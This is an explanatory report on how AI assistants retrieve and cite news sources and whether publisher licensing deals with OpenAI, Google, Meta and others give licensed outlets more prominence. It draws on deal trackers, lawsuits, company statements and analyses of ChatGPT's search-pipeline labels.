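# Publisher licensing deals and the sources AI assistants trust and cite

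## How AI assistants find sources, and what publishers have sold them

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity answer questions in prose, usually with links to web pages when the question is about recent events. Since 2023, several of the companies behind them have also signed licensing deals, which let them use a publisher's content in exchange for money or other benefits. A company may therefore pay a newspaper and also run the software that chooses between that newspaper and its rivals as sources. People disagree about whether the payment affects the choice. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a web page gets into an answer and what the contracts cover.

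### From a question to a link

Suppose that on the evening of a central bank meeting, someone asks an assistant why interest rates went up. The assistant's language model learned from text written before the meeting. Developers train the model to send a request to a search tool instead of answering directly when a question seems to be about recent events. If no search runs, the answer is based on training alone and may not include links.

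The request often holds several queries, such as one for the decision, one for the latest inflation figures and perhaps one for market reactions. Marketers call this set of searches the query fan-out, and Seer Interactive's *July 2026 Insights and Action Items* (2026) describes it as the model's behind-the-scenes research. The queries go to a search index, which is a searchable collection of stored pages or extracts, and a ranked list comes back with titles, addresses and short passages. This ranking happens before the model processes any article text. Software then passes text from some of the results to the model, sometimes after fetching the full page. The whole step, from query to text, is called retrieval.

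The model receives those passages, writes the answer, and inserts markers that tie statements to particular pages. The interface turns the markers into links and may add a list of further sources or a box with a headline and a logo. A licensing deal could affect nearly any of these steps. It could put full articles into the index where a rival has only a headline, change the ranking, or alter only the display.

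Counting links shows only the end of this chain. A *retrieved source* is a page whose text reached the model, whether or not the answer credits it. A *cited source* is a page that the answer links as support for a statement. A brand mention is weaker than either, since an answer can include "according to Reuters" but link to a local site that carried the Reuters story.

Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved made it into its final answers. The figure comes from research covering more than 548,000 pages by AirOps, a company that sells software for AI search visibility. Pachal warns against treating the other 85% as worthless, citing a study of 1.4 million prompts by Ahrefs, a seller of search marketing tools, in which ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit to understand topics but rarely credited it. A publisher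 can thus supply much of an answer's substance without being cited, and citation counts miss that use.

### Crawlers, and what a block does

AI assistants get most pages through crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy what they find. AI companies run several crawlers for different jobs, and a site's owner can set rules for each by name in robots.txt, a text file listing which programs may fetch which parts of the site. According to OpenAI's crawler documentation, publishers can set rules independently for GPTBot, which gathers training material, and OAI-SearchBot, which serves search, so they can block the first and allow the second. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A third program, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page live when a user's request calls for it. Anthropic also separates ClaudeBot, which it uses for training, from Claude-SearchBot, according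 to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

The effects of a block differ accordingly:

- A block on GPTBot keeps a site out of future training crawls. It does nothing to models that OpenAI has already trained, and it leaves ChatGPT search unaffected.
- A block on OAI-SearchBot removes a site from ChatGPT's search answers, though the site can still appear as a navigational link, as ICODA, a marketing vendor, notes from OpenAI's documentation.
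- A block on ChatGPT-User in robots.txt may have no effect. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* describes an edit of 9 December 2025 in which OpenAI removed the wording that this program would follow the file.

According to TollBit data reported by Digiday, 42% of ChatGPT-User's fetches in late 2025 reached content on sites that had explicitly blocked it in robots.txt. TollBit sells publishers a system for charging bots, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such numbers, but the finding is consistent with the change in OpenAI's documentation. To enforce a block, a publisher needs a bot-protection service such as Cloudflare or Akamai. OpenAI's help page for advertisers lists these services as a separate layer that can stop its crawlers.

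When a publisher blocks an AI company's crawlers, the company can still get the publisher's articles in other ways. Brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily crawl the web themselves and sell access to the results, often to AI developers. The New York Times and three other newspapers sued the search company Brave in November 2026, alleging that it scrapes news and sells it to AI companies including Anthropic, Perplexity and Mistral. A news agency's articles also appear on the sites of hundreds of its customers, any of which may allow the crawlers that the agency blocks.

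### What a deal can contain

The oldest component of these deals is training rights, which allow an AI company to use articles to build a model. The Associated Press (AP) granted OpenAI these rights in July 2023 for part of its text archive going back to 1985. Such a licence does not by itself put articles into a search index, so any effect on citation would have to be indirect.

Publishers next sold display rights, which let an assistant show summaries, excerpts and links. Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, Politico and Business Insider, sold OpenAI both display and training rights in December 2023, including rights to paywalled articles. OpenAI's March 2024 agreements with Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa Media also covered both, according to OpenAI's *Global news partnerships*. Later contracts often separate the two. Le Monde's May 2025 deal with Perplexity covers answers with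 links but excludes training, according to a running list of deals and lawsuits kept by Press Gazette, a British journalism trade publication.

According to an undated Press Gazette article, OpenAI's deals give publishers extra prominence in ChatGPT through large feature boxes that appear for certain prompts. Some publishers told the publication privately that their traffic from ChatGPT had grown. The larger boxes could produce that growth even if ChatGPT selected partners no more often than before.

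Some contracts also set up a partner feed, through which a publisher sends articles directly to the AI company. AP agreed in January 2025 to deliver real-time news to Google for Gemini, and Agence France-Presse gave the French company Mistral its full text output in six languages for the assistant Le Chat. OpenAI's partners also send it content directly, according to *The Complete Guide to OpenAI Partnerships*, compiled by the marketing agency Foundation. A feed may be fresher and more complete than a crawl, so it could raise a publisher's citations even if nobody designed the ranking to favor partners. Some deals also cover archives, such as the 101 years of issues that Time opened to OpenAI.

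AI companies may pay publishers partly in kind. The Brazilian groups Folha and UOL received access to OpenAI's API, its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise. The Atlantic got privileged access to OpenAI's technology and said it would help shape how news surfaces in future products. No public announcement goes much further toward giving a publisher a say in the system's design. OpenAI's money helped the news site Axios open four local newsrooms.

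Cash payments to publishers are either fixed or tied to use. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) examined 73 public data deals, 26 of them for news, and found that the payment was often a lump sum. Their main example is News Corp's five-year contract with OpenAI. Among the usage-based deals, Perplexity shares advertising revenue when an answer references a member publisher's work, the start-up ProRata pays out half of its revenue from answers, and Amazon pays the British publisher Reach according to how much the Nova model and the Alexa assistant use its articles. Pachal observes a shift towards usage-based payment. In July 2026, Cloudflare stopped charging AI companies per crawl in favour of payment when content contributes to an answer. Under such terms, what an AI company pays depends on which sources its assistant chooses,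 which creates incentives that a flat fee does not.

Public announcements of licensing deals promise attribution and links. None in Press Gazette's list promises a rank or a number of citations, though Meta said it would link prominently to its partners. The contracts may promise more, but the large bilateral deals are confidential, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*. OpenAI says any site can appear in ChatGPT search if it admits OAI-SearchBot. According to Foundation, the company does not disclose whether direct feeds and agreed attribution terms make a partner's pages more likely to be cited.

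### The deals from 2023 to December 2026

After AP and Axel Springer, the largest group of well-known titles signed with OpenAI in 2024: the Financial Times in April, Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), News Corp, Vox Media and The Atlantic in May, Time in June, Condé Nast in August, Hearst in October and the specialist publisher Future in December. Perplexity began its revenue-sharing programme that July, and Reuters became Meta's first news partner in October. The Guardian and The Washington Post signed with OpenAI in early 2025. Amazon signed The New York Times in May 2025, but that deal does not give ChatGPT or any other company's assistant access to the paper's content. Each deal has one home platform, the assistant run by the AI company that signed it, and many publishers have deals with several AI companies.

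Two more large buyers appeared in December 2025. Meta signed deals with CNN, Fox News, USA Today, Le Monde and others for its Meta AI assistant. Google began paying a group of publishers under a pilot for AI features in Google News and Gemini. Google did not call this licensing, but it fits the definition used here.

Over the same years, the contracts shifted from training toward attribution and live access. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts two deals for attribution or live access in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), an interview with Rob Kelly, who keeps a log of such contracts, also finds that training is becoming less common in them. The shift matters for citation because live access feeds the retrieval step directly.

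In 2026 OpenAI signed publishers in new countries. Folha and UOL signed in May, and the publishers of The Times of India and The Indian Express signed in September. The media division of the luxury group LVMH followed on 16 November, bringing articles from Les Echos and Le Parisien into ChatGPT's answers (Dobler, 2026, *LVMH-Mediensparte geht Partnerschaft mit OpenAI ein*). Two days later OpenAI announced a deal with Groupe Figaro for summaries, excerpts and links from current reporting and the archive. An industry figure had told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. France and India no longer fit that description, though the deals still show a preference for big publishers.

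Pachal wrote in late October that publishers waiting for large deals might no longer be getting them, and cited a publishing executive whose talks had nearly stopped. Publishers that already had deals made several more in the following weeks. Condé Nast signed a multi-year deal with Meta, according to Davies (2026) in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Future (2026) announced on 3 December that it had renewed its partnership with OpenAI. Apple has offered terms to more than 20 news organisations for its Siri assistant, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. Adweek, citing two unnamed people, reported in November that Anthropic had signed AP for live election results. This would be Anthropic's first deal with a news publisher, but neither party has confirmed it.

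The number of deals varies with who is counting and what they include. The fullest public mapping is *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) by OtterlyAI and PressRanger, two companies that sell AI search monitoring and public relations software. It lists 91 confirmed agreements between AI companies and publishers up to 28 July 2026, covering 314 web domains. Kelly's log had reached 99 by September. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker from the public relations trade site Everything-PR, last updated on 26 November, puts Google's pilot at more than 400 publications by October, so the July study is already out of date for Google.

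Few licensing deals have a publicly known price. OtterlyAI and PressRanger find reported values for only two of their 91 deals: Meta's with News Corp, at up to $50 million a year, and Amazon's with The New York Times, at $20 million to $25 million. That count is too low, because the press has also reported more than $250 million over five years for News Corp's contract with OpenAI and about $13 million a year for Axel Springer's. Everything-PR finds a figure for roughly one deal in five, though most of those figures have not been confirmed by both sides. Few figures can be traced to a company's own accounts. Informa, a business information group, disclosed an initial fee of more than $10 million from Microsoft, and the estimate of at least $16 million a year for People Inc. comes from its parent company's filings. In Jia and colleagues' wider sample, 57 of 73 deals had no disclosed amount.

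It can also be unclear whether a deal is in force. AP's archive contract with OpenAI ran out in mid-2025 and neither side has announced a renewal, although AP began supplying OpenAI with election results in May 2026 under a separate agreement. The Italian group GEDI announced a deal in 2024, Italy's privacy regulator warned it, and GEDI said it had not yet sent OpenAI anything. Vox Media has agreed to sell its titles to two buyers, and neither has said whether Vox's OpenAI contract carries over. Any study that sorts publishers into licensed and unlicensed has to decide how to classify these cases.

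### Who has sued, and who blocks

The New York Times, the best-known litigant, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 after nine months of negotiation with OpenAI. The case has survived motions to dismiss and remains in the pre-trial stage. In January 2026 the judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The Seattle Times and Newsday sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2026, and by then publishers had brought more than a dozen cases against OpenAI, according to *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Both papers had earlier accepted AI fellowships that the two companies helped to fund.

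Publishers commonly sue one AI company and license their content to another. The table shows the position of some prominent publishers as of early December 2026, based mainly on trackers from Everything-PR and Press Gazette.

| Publisher | Deals with | Lawsuits against | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta, Apple | Perplexity, Brave | Perplexity case survived a motion to dismiss in August 2025; Brave suit dates from July 2026 |
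| The New York Times | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity, Brave | OpenAI case in pre-trial; Brave suit dates from November 2026 |
| USA Today Co. | Perplexity, Microsoft, Meta | OpenAI | October 2026 claim for $250 million, on hold pending rulings in other cases |
| CNN | Meta, Google | Perplexity | Suit dates from May 2026 |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Amazon, Meta | Cohere, jointly with other publishers | Publishers won the first round |
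| Ziff Davis (CNET, PCMag) | None listed | OpenAI | Suit dates from April 2025 |
| Folha de S.Paulo | OpenAI, Google | None now | August 2025 suit against OpenAI ended with the deal of May 2026 |

News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in November 2026 that his company would try to get AI firms to pay, and warned that otherwise "we'll sue you." Folha went from a lawsuit to a partnership in nine months. Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sued Anthropic in October 2026. The New York Times is also trying a collective approach. Tobitt (2026) reported in October, in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, that it had joined SPUR, a coalition that seeks common standards for AI licensing. The BBC, which threatened Perplexity with an injunction in June 2025, had no deal on Press Gazette's list as of the end of May 2026.

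Some publishers that sell licenses to AI companies also block bots they haven't approved. In May 2026 Dow Jones, the News Corp subsidiary that publishes The Wall Street Journal, changed its robots.txt files to refuse all bots by default. It approves more than 60 by name and tells AI companies to negotiate. People Inc., which has deals with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, faces tens of thousands of distinct bots a day and admits 38. If an unlicensed publisher blocks bots this way, it may disappear from an assistant's answers because the assistant cannot get its pages, while a licensed publisher stays available through an approved crawler or a feed. The assistant would then cite the licensed publisher more often, even if payment had no effect on how it ranked sources.

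## Three views of what the deals do

People who follow the deals disagree about how a contract affects a publisher's place in AI answers. Some think a deal makes assistants feature the publisher more prominently. Others think assistants cite licensed publishers because those publishers are large, trusted and open to crawlers, and would cite them about as often without a contract. A third group, mostly publishers and AI companies, argues that licensed journalism should have a larger place in answers because it is more reliable and somebody has to pay for it.

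### Payment buys prominence

The claim means that the AI company gives the publisher prominence as well as cash in return for its content. This differs from advertising, where the publisher would pay the AI company for prominence.

The most direct evidence is a slide deck, obtained by the trade magazine Adweek in 2024, that OpenAI used to recruit news organisations to its Preferred Publisher Program. According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, Adweek reported that the deck offered members "priority placement", "richer brand expression" and "more prominent link treatments" in chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"* adds that only "select, high-quality editorial partners" could join, and that they would receive payments based on the number of views. Their content could appear as hover links, links anchored in the text and inline quotes,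 all leading back to the original article. OpenAI would get their archives for training and their current articles, which Adweek's sources thought were the main point.

OpenAI told Adweek that the leaked version of the deck was outdated and contained "a number of mischaracterizations", but its reply, as The Decoder reports it, does not identify the errors. Even if the deck was accurate, "priority placement" could mean either that ChatGPT picks a member's article over a rival's or that it gives a better spot on the screen to an article it has already picked. The link formats in the deck and the feature boxes that partners later received fit the second meaning better. The deck was also a sales pitch, and nobody outside the deals knows how much of its wording reached the signed contracts.

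The public announcements are more careful. Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023) reported that users would see summaries of selected Axel Springer articles "in response to certain user prompts". OpenAI (2025) promised ChatGPT's users "direct access" to the Guardian's reporting and "extended summaries" of it, to broaden the newspaper's reach. A critic can fairly ask how ChatGPT would do this without showing the Guardian to people who would otherwise have seen another paper. Other announcements, such as OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), give the company permission to display a publisher's articles but state no duty to use them. OpenAI's announcement of its Axios deal, as Foundation Inc reproduces it, credited the partnerships with bringing summaries from "trusted media outlets" into ChatGPT search, and the same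 sentence also covers "any publication that chooses to participate in our search ecosystem".

Felix Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, gave a reason to expect ChatGPT search to favour OpenAI's partners even if their deals don't promise them higher placement. On 1 November 2024, the day after ChatGPT search launched, Alex Mahadevan tested it for Poynter (2024) and found that most of the first 100 links went to partners. Simon told him that such anecdotes called for caution, but that "it should not be surprising if the system predominantly links to responses from partners". He thought this had probably been part of the deals, which let OpenAI display news without attracting more lawsuits. On that account, partners have an advantage because using their work carries less legal risk. In a possible sign of this, ChatGPT declined to give Mahadevan excerpts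 from the South Florida Sun Sentinel and cited the paper's lawsuit against OpenAI. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, though he got similar replies when he asked for New York Times articles.

Later statements of the view are blunter. In *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, says that AI tools "pay for and prioritise some outlets" while excluding others that block access. It points to the Guardian, an OpenAI partner that was ChatGPT's top source in IPPR's test, and to the BBC, which had tried to block AI companies and did not appear in ChatGPT at all. Profound, which sells tools for tracking visibility in AI answers, says the partnerships "affect which sources get cited". OtterlyAI and PressRanger write that OpenAI "visibly rewards its licensed publishers", but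 their method notes describe the finding as association rather than causation. Firms like these sell advice on where brands should seek coverage, and a rule such as "aim for OpenAI's partners" is easy to sell.

### Partners who wanted more

Journalists at two of OpenAI's partners complained that the deals had brought their work too little prominence. In June 2024 the union at Business Insider, which belongs to Axel Springer, wrote to management that it was worried OpenAI "may be downplaying rather than elevating our works", as Deck reported in *Business Insider's owner signed a huge OpenAI deal* (2024). The union said managers had presented ChatGPT as a new source of traffic, or at least visibility (Roush, 2024). Members repeatedly tried to get ChatGPT to link to the site's scoops, but it did not, "even when explicitly instructed to do so", according to MediaPost's *'Business Insider' Reporters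 Say OpenAI Is Not Linking To Their Scoops*. Staff at The Atlantic wrote in an open letter, quoted by Futurism, that ChatGPT sent readers "to aggregations of our original reporting rather than to our actual site".

Managers at the partner publishers were more patient. Anna Bross, a spokesperson for The Atlantic, told Nieman Lab that taking part in AI search early "could be an important way to help build our audience in the future". OpenAI and Rhonda Taylor of the Financial Times both said that the new way of citing publishers was still under development.

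The complaints support both sides of the argument. They show that people at a partner newsroom understood the deal as a promise of visibility, which is what critics suspect. They also show that in mid-2024 a signed contract was not enough to make ChatGPT link to a partner's own investigations, and that ChatGPT often used a free summary on another site instead. But both letters predate ChatGPT search, so they are weak evidence of how the current system picks its sources.

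### Large publishers would do well anyway

Vince Nero wrote *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* to debunk the idea that marketers should court licensed publishers. He works for BuzzStream, which sells software for contacting journalists and websites. Nero grants that ChatGPT cites OpenAI's partners far more than Google's AI products do, but argues that this is mostly correlation. By his count, OpenAI had 17 publisher partnerships in March 2026 and Google had one. Seven of the ten most-cited news sites in his data, which covers both ChatGPT and Google's products, belonged to OpenAI's partners. If a company signs the outlets that every search engine already favours, its assistant will cite its partners heavily even if no one programs it to.

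OpenAI's account of how it chose its partners supports him. Varun Shetty, its vice president of media partnerships, told a conference in June 2026 that the company had looked at the countries where people used ChatGPT most and wanted "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in each (Tobitt, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*, 2026). So the partners were prominent before they signed, and any comparison between them and the average news site will mix up the effect of the contract with the reasons OpenAI offered it.

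Nero also points to a deal that seems to have had no effect. The Associated Press sends Google a real-time feed for Gemini, yet his data contained no Gemini citation of AP. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, reports a comparable result for OpenAI's own search index, which served licensed and unlicensed sites no differently. Even OtterlyAI and PressRanger, who think OpenAI's deals matter, attribute Microsoft Copilot's preference for licensed publishers to the publishers' size. Copilot favours them whichever AI company signed them, and many of them are large.

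Nero says that the deals have no reason to affect citations, because the deals typically supply training data while citations come from live search. This explanation is a weaker part of his case, since it fits AP's 2023 archive licence with OpenAI but not the many contracts that cover display, live access or a feed.

Access is harder for sceptics to use as an explanation than size. Blocking can explain the BBC's absence from ChatGPT without any favouritism. But a publisher may open its site to a crawler only because it has been paid to. In that case the access is a result of the deal, and the sceptic can't treat it as an alternative explanation.

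### What the AI companies say about ranking

OpenAI has denied favouring partners since it launched ChatGPT search. At the launch, it said the tool "won't preference" publishers with deals (Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI brings search features to ChatGPT in challenge to Google*). Adam Fry, who spoke for the product, said partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries", according to The Verge, as quoted by Poynter. The word "automatically" leaves open whether partners could gain priority in some other way. OpenAI also promises in *Publishers and Developers* that any public website can appear, but that promise doesn't cover how sites are ranked.

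Partners could still influence ranking without any rule that names them. OpenAI told Ghaffary that it had used their feedback on how ChatGPT decides which articles are most relevant, and on the length of summaries and quotations. A standard of relevance that large newspapers helped to shape may favour large newspapers, even if the software applies it to every site alike. In *OpenAI's 2026*, Arnould (2026) reports that Shetty has also described ChatGPT search as giving answers grounded in "high-quality trusted publishers". If the company ranks by trust and also picks its partners by trust, partners will rank higher and the denial will still be true. Shetty expects personalisation to have the opposite effect and lead to "a diverse set of publishers" that includes niche ones.

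Perplexity has given the plainest answer. In *Q&A with Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships* (Digiday, December 2024), the interviewer asked Chan whether the search algorithm prioritised publishers in the company's programme. "The short answer is, no," she said, adding that membership "doesn't mean that they surface higher or lower". She was considering a badge for partners to encourage clicks. She also described a dashboard showing partners which queries they appeared in, and suggested that a publisher that did well on travel questions could work with Perplexity to "crawl or surface up more travel content". That would raise the publisher's citations without changing the algorithm. Perplexity has since dropped advertising, which funded the payments Chan described.

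Google made its most exact statement before its AI deals. In *How Google invests in news*, an undated post that cites figures from 2018, it wrote that search results "must be determined by relevance—not by commercial partnerships". In *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson describes the newer arrangements, in which Google pays for "enhanced content rights and specialized delivery methods" and is testing payments to websites whose content makes AI answers fresher and more factual. He does not repeat the promise for AI answers. Google also pays more than 5,500 European publications to display previews of their articles in Search, including its AI features. Because it pays so many, a payment from Google distinguishes a European newspaper much less than a deal with OpenAI does.

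Microsoft's executives talk about the deals' results rather than their effect on ranking. In Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its 'click-to-sign' publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar, a vice president at Microsoft AI, said that access to premium content brought "a marked improvement" in successful sessions, clicks and citations. He gave no figures, and the remark is compatible with a ranking that ignores payment, since premium content may be cited more simply because it is better. The issue has hardly arisen for Anthropic, as OtterlyAI and PressRanger, whose list runs to July 2026, name no publisher deals with the company.

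### A tilt toward licensed journalism can be defended

Publishers and AI companies argue that assistants should rely on professional journalism and that AI companies should pay for it. They accept that licensed outlets will then be more visible, but few people say outright that a source should be favored over a better one because of a licensing deal.

One argument for the deals is that they make assistants' answers more accurate. In Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), Tim Frank, a corporate vice president, argues that an answer to a question such as whether two medications interact is only as good as the content behind it. Much of the authoritative content, he says, is behind paywalls or in specialised archives, where an assistant cannot use it without a licence. In its own tests with Copilot, Microsoft found that premium content "meaningfully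 improves response quality". Paulo Samia, chief executive of the Brazilian publisher UOL, made the same case for news in OpenAI's announcement of its deal with UOL (2026). He said that AI platforms benefit from reliable sources, so it is "only natural that they partner with the creators of high-quality content".

The other part of the argument is that deals help pay for reporting, which is expensive. An assistant that answers a reader's question leaves them less reason to visit the newspaper. Dmitry Shevelenko of Perplexity told Editor & Publisher that without a healthy publishing industry his company's product would wither. Owen Meredith, who heads Britain's News Media Association, says in IPPR's press release that payment rewards "the trusted journalism that enables AI to be accurate and up to date". On this reasoning, a deal protects the supply of facts that later answers depend on.

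Defenders can also argue that an assistant that gave professional journalism no preference might rely on worse sources. Anyone can publish a page designed to be retrieved, and propagandists and content farms offer theirs for free. Some early results were poor. When Mahadevan asked ChatGPT for news from Florida cities, it offered him two real estate blogs, and when he asked whom to vote for, it gave him the ballot recommendations of Reason, a libertarian magazine. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) found ChatGPT citing a plagiarised copy of a New York Times article. The Times was suing OpenAI at the time, and a licence might have given ChatGPT access to the original.

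These arguments support paying for journalism and preferring good sources. They give less support to preferring licensed sources, because a licence is a poor proxy for quality. OpenAI's partners include the tabloids New York Post and The Sun, both of which turned up in Mahadevan's searches, while The New York Times and the BBC have no deal with it. The Decoder objects that a private company is deciding which outlets count as high quality using unpublished criteria. AI companies could also pay publishers without favouring them in answers. IPPR wants collective licences that cover a wide range of publishers, so that money would reach journalism without concentrating attention on the few outlets an AI company chose to sign. A defender of the present deals would have to show that partners' pages are usually better than the pages they displace from answers.

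### Where the views part

Much of the quarrel is over facts that outsiders can at least partly test:

- Does an assistant's search index hold more of a partner's text, or rank it higher, than it does for a similar site without a deal?
- Do partners get more citations than unlicensed publishers of the same size that cover the same subjects?
- If they do, did the gap open after the contract, and did ranking, access or display open it?
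- Are answers that lean on licensed journalism more accurate?

People could agree on all four and still disagree about what to make of them. Suppose that partners gain only because a contract keeps their pages available while other publishers stay blocked. Someone who cares about favouritism would see nothing wrong with the ranking, but someone who cares about what readers get to see would still object because the BBC is missing from the answer. People may also disagree about who should decide which outlets are trustworthy, and about whether an assistant should be allowed to favour a good source that its developer pays.

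According to Arnould, OpenAI promised in January 2026 that advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would carry a label. Critics of the deals would like similar disclosure about publishers. A defender could reply that newspapers don't put a warning on every story from a news agency they subscribe to. But a newspaper's editors are responsible for what they print, and Shetty describes OpenAI as "not a newsroom".

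## What ChatGPT's data traffic shows about licensed content

For two months in 2026, anyone with a web browser could see the labels that ChatGPT's servers attached to every web result they sent, which showed what part of OpenAI's search system had supplied it. One label marked OpenAI's own search index. Consultants who help websites appear in AI answers used the labels to check whether that index handled licensed publishers differently. The first consultant to publish an answer was wrong and retracted it a few weeks later.

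### Labels in the browser

ChatGPT's servers send the browser a stream of structured data, and the chat window displays only part of it as text, links and logos. The stream is encrypted in transit, but the browser decrypts it, so a user can open the browser's developer tools, ask a question and read everything that came back. Suganthan Mohanadasan, who co-founded an agency that sells help with AI search visibility, gives the steps in *How ChatGPT Actually Picks Sources*.

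The record for a TechRadar article, for example, held the site's name, the address, an extract, the publication date and a field called result_source with the value "labrador". Tomek Rudzki of Peec AI, which sells AI search monitoring, dates the field from 21 May to 21 July 2026. In *ChatGPT built its own search index*, he lists the four values it took:

- *labrador* is OpenAI's own search index.
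- *bright* is very probably Bright Data, a company that collects web pages and search results in bulk.
- *oxylabs* is Bright Data's rival Oxylabs, which supplied news results.
- *serp*, short for "search engine results page", is a smaller channel that mostly carried news.

OpenAI has not documented these names, so their meanings are inferences, though good ones. The French search consultancy Resoneo reran the search queries ChatGPT had written on Google and Bing. Resoneo's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) reports that about a third of the addresses labelled bright appeared on Google's first page, against one in twenty on Bing's. Of the titles that matched Google's, nine in ten were identical to the character, including the point where Google cuts them off. Results labelled labrador resembled neither engine's. OpenAI has since confirmed that it has an index, though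 not under the name labrador. A help page quoted by Search Engine Roundtable refers to "OpenAI's indexed and cached web content".

A single capture of ChatGPT's traffic is enough to prove that a field exists. The first reading went wrong on how often each value appears, which depends on the account, the country and the questions asked.

### The licensed tier that wasn't

In June 2026 Mohanadasan logged about 1,240 source records from a few dozen searches on his paid ChatGPT account. Results from the pipeline called labrador came from Reuters, The Guardian, The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and a few reference sites. Their extracts ran to about 1,080 characters, far longer than those from the other pipelines. He wrote that labrador "looks like a licensed tier" and that only national newspapers could realistically join it. The guess was reasonable, because several of those papers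 have OpenAI deals, but the list also included Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv, which are free to read.

Readers sent Mohanadasan captures that didn't fit his claim. Simone De Palma, on a free account in Italy, saw labrador on every publisher citation, including those of small Italian sites. David Konitzny, in Germany, saw a fifth value, bing, which had never appeared on Mohanadasan's account. Mohanadasan checked his latest 30 conversations and counted 558 results from bright, 21 from labrador and 16 from serp. He withdrew the claim on 14 July, according to Search Engine Journal. "I over-reached," he wrote in *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*. On his account, ChatGPT sent most questions to scraped Google results and used labrador mainly for major media, so the index had seemed to him to be limited to big publishers.

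Resoneo's study used a much wider sample of 1,249 answers, captured in July on free, paid and logged-out accounts in several countries, with the same prompts repeated across account types. Among results from the same pipeline, Resoneo found that a deal "changes nothing about the treatment". Hundreds of outlets without an agreement had extracts of the same format, length and freshness as OpenAI's partners. The long extracts that had impressed Mohanadasan were machine-written summaries of news articles, typically about 1,100 characters long, and unlicensed outlets got them too.

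This is strong evidence against a closed tier. A single unlicensed site in the index would refute it, and De Palma's small Italian sites are further evidence against it. The evidence that treatment is exactly equal is weaker. Resoneo gives no breakdown by publisher, and 489 of its answers carried no label. It identified the pipeline for those answers from the format of the results, including the length of the extract, so finding that the extracts have the same length would be partly circular. The 760 labelled answers avoid this problem, but Resoneo doesn't say which answers it used for the comparison. It also sells search consulting, which benefits from the news that small sites can get into ChatGPT.

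OpenAI's plans for the index also suggest a general search engine rather than a catalogue of partners' content. Rudzki cites Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who testified in the Google antitrust trial that OpenAI began building an index in 2023 and hoped to answer 80% of queries from it by the end of that year. Rudzki found that labrador is a family of indexes for web pages, PDFs, videos, medical and legal material and other categories. News has separate layers for the last day, the last week and everything older. Licensed publishers could in principle have an advantage in the newest layer that a comparison across the whole index would average out.

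### How partner articles get in

Publishers' articles enter the index in different ways. Jérôme Salomon of Oncrawl, who studies server logs of crawler visits and worked with Resoneo, says ChatGPT can use articles from partners' feeds before any crawler has visited them. OpenAI's crawlers visit these articles later, but less often than articles that took the ordinary route. A partner that judges its presence in ChatGPT by crawler visits will therefore underestimate it.

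Reuters provides the best evidence for such a channel. In Resoneo's captures from the ChatGPT app, Reuters appeared 120 times, more than any other news site. Resoneo then made ten requests aimed at Reuters through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use the models, and none produced a Reuters source. The model ran 47 searches restricted to reuters.com, and all of them returned no results, although Reuters' related domains worked normally.

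Resoneo concludes that the app gets Reuters articles through a direct channel that doesn't depend on crawling. This is plausible, because a crawled index shared by both products should have returned something. Another possibility is that OpenAI holds the articles in one place and withholds them from developers, perhaps because its rights cover only ChatGPT. Either way, OpenAI seems to have a special arrangement for Reuters articles. However, Resoneo doesn't say whether Reuters has a contract with OpenAI, and the agency's deal with Meta wouldn't cover ChatGPT. A separate channel is therefore likely, but the evidence doesn't show that it resulted from a licensing deal.

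Le Monde has a deal with OpenAI. In one answer captured on 30 July, its articles appeared seven times as "news" results, with 180-word summaries, and once as a "search" result, with a 32-word extract. Resoneo believes that "news" results are articles the publisher sent to OpenAI and "search" results are articles a crawler found. If so, the model gets nearly six times as much text from an article the publisher sent.

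But this reading conflicts with Resoneo's other findings. Hundreds of unlicensed outlets had the same long news summaries, and presumably they don't all have a partner feed. Every result from oxylabs, which scrapes Google, also had the type "news". So the type alone doesn't show that an article was pushed, even if Le Monde's articles did arrive that way.

Ordinary crawling may not get a page into OpenAI's index. Resoneo watched a test domain for sixteen days. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, visited all eight test pages that it could reach through links and none of the eight that appeared only in the site's list of pages, but even the pages it visited did not enter the index. An established newspaper probably does better than a test site, but it can't control when OpenAI indexes an article.

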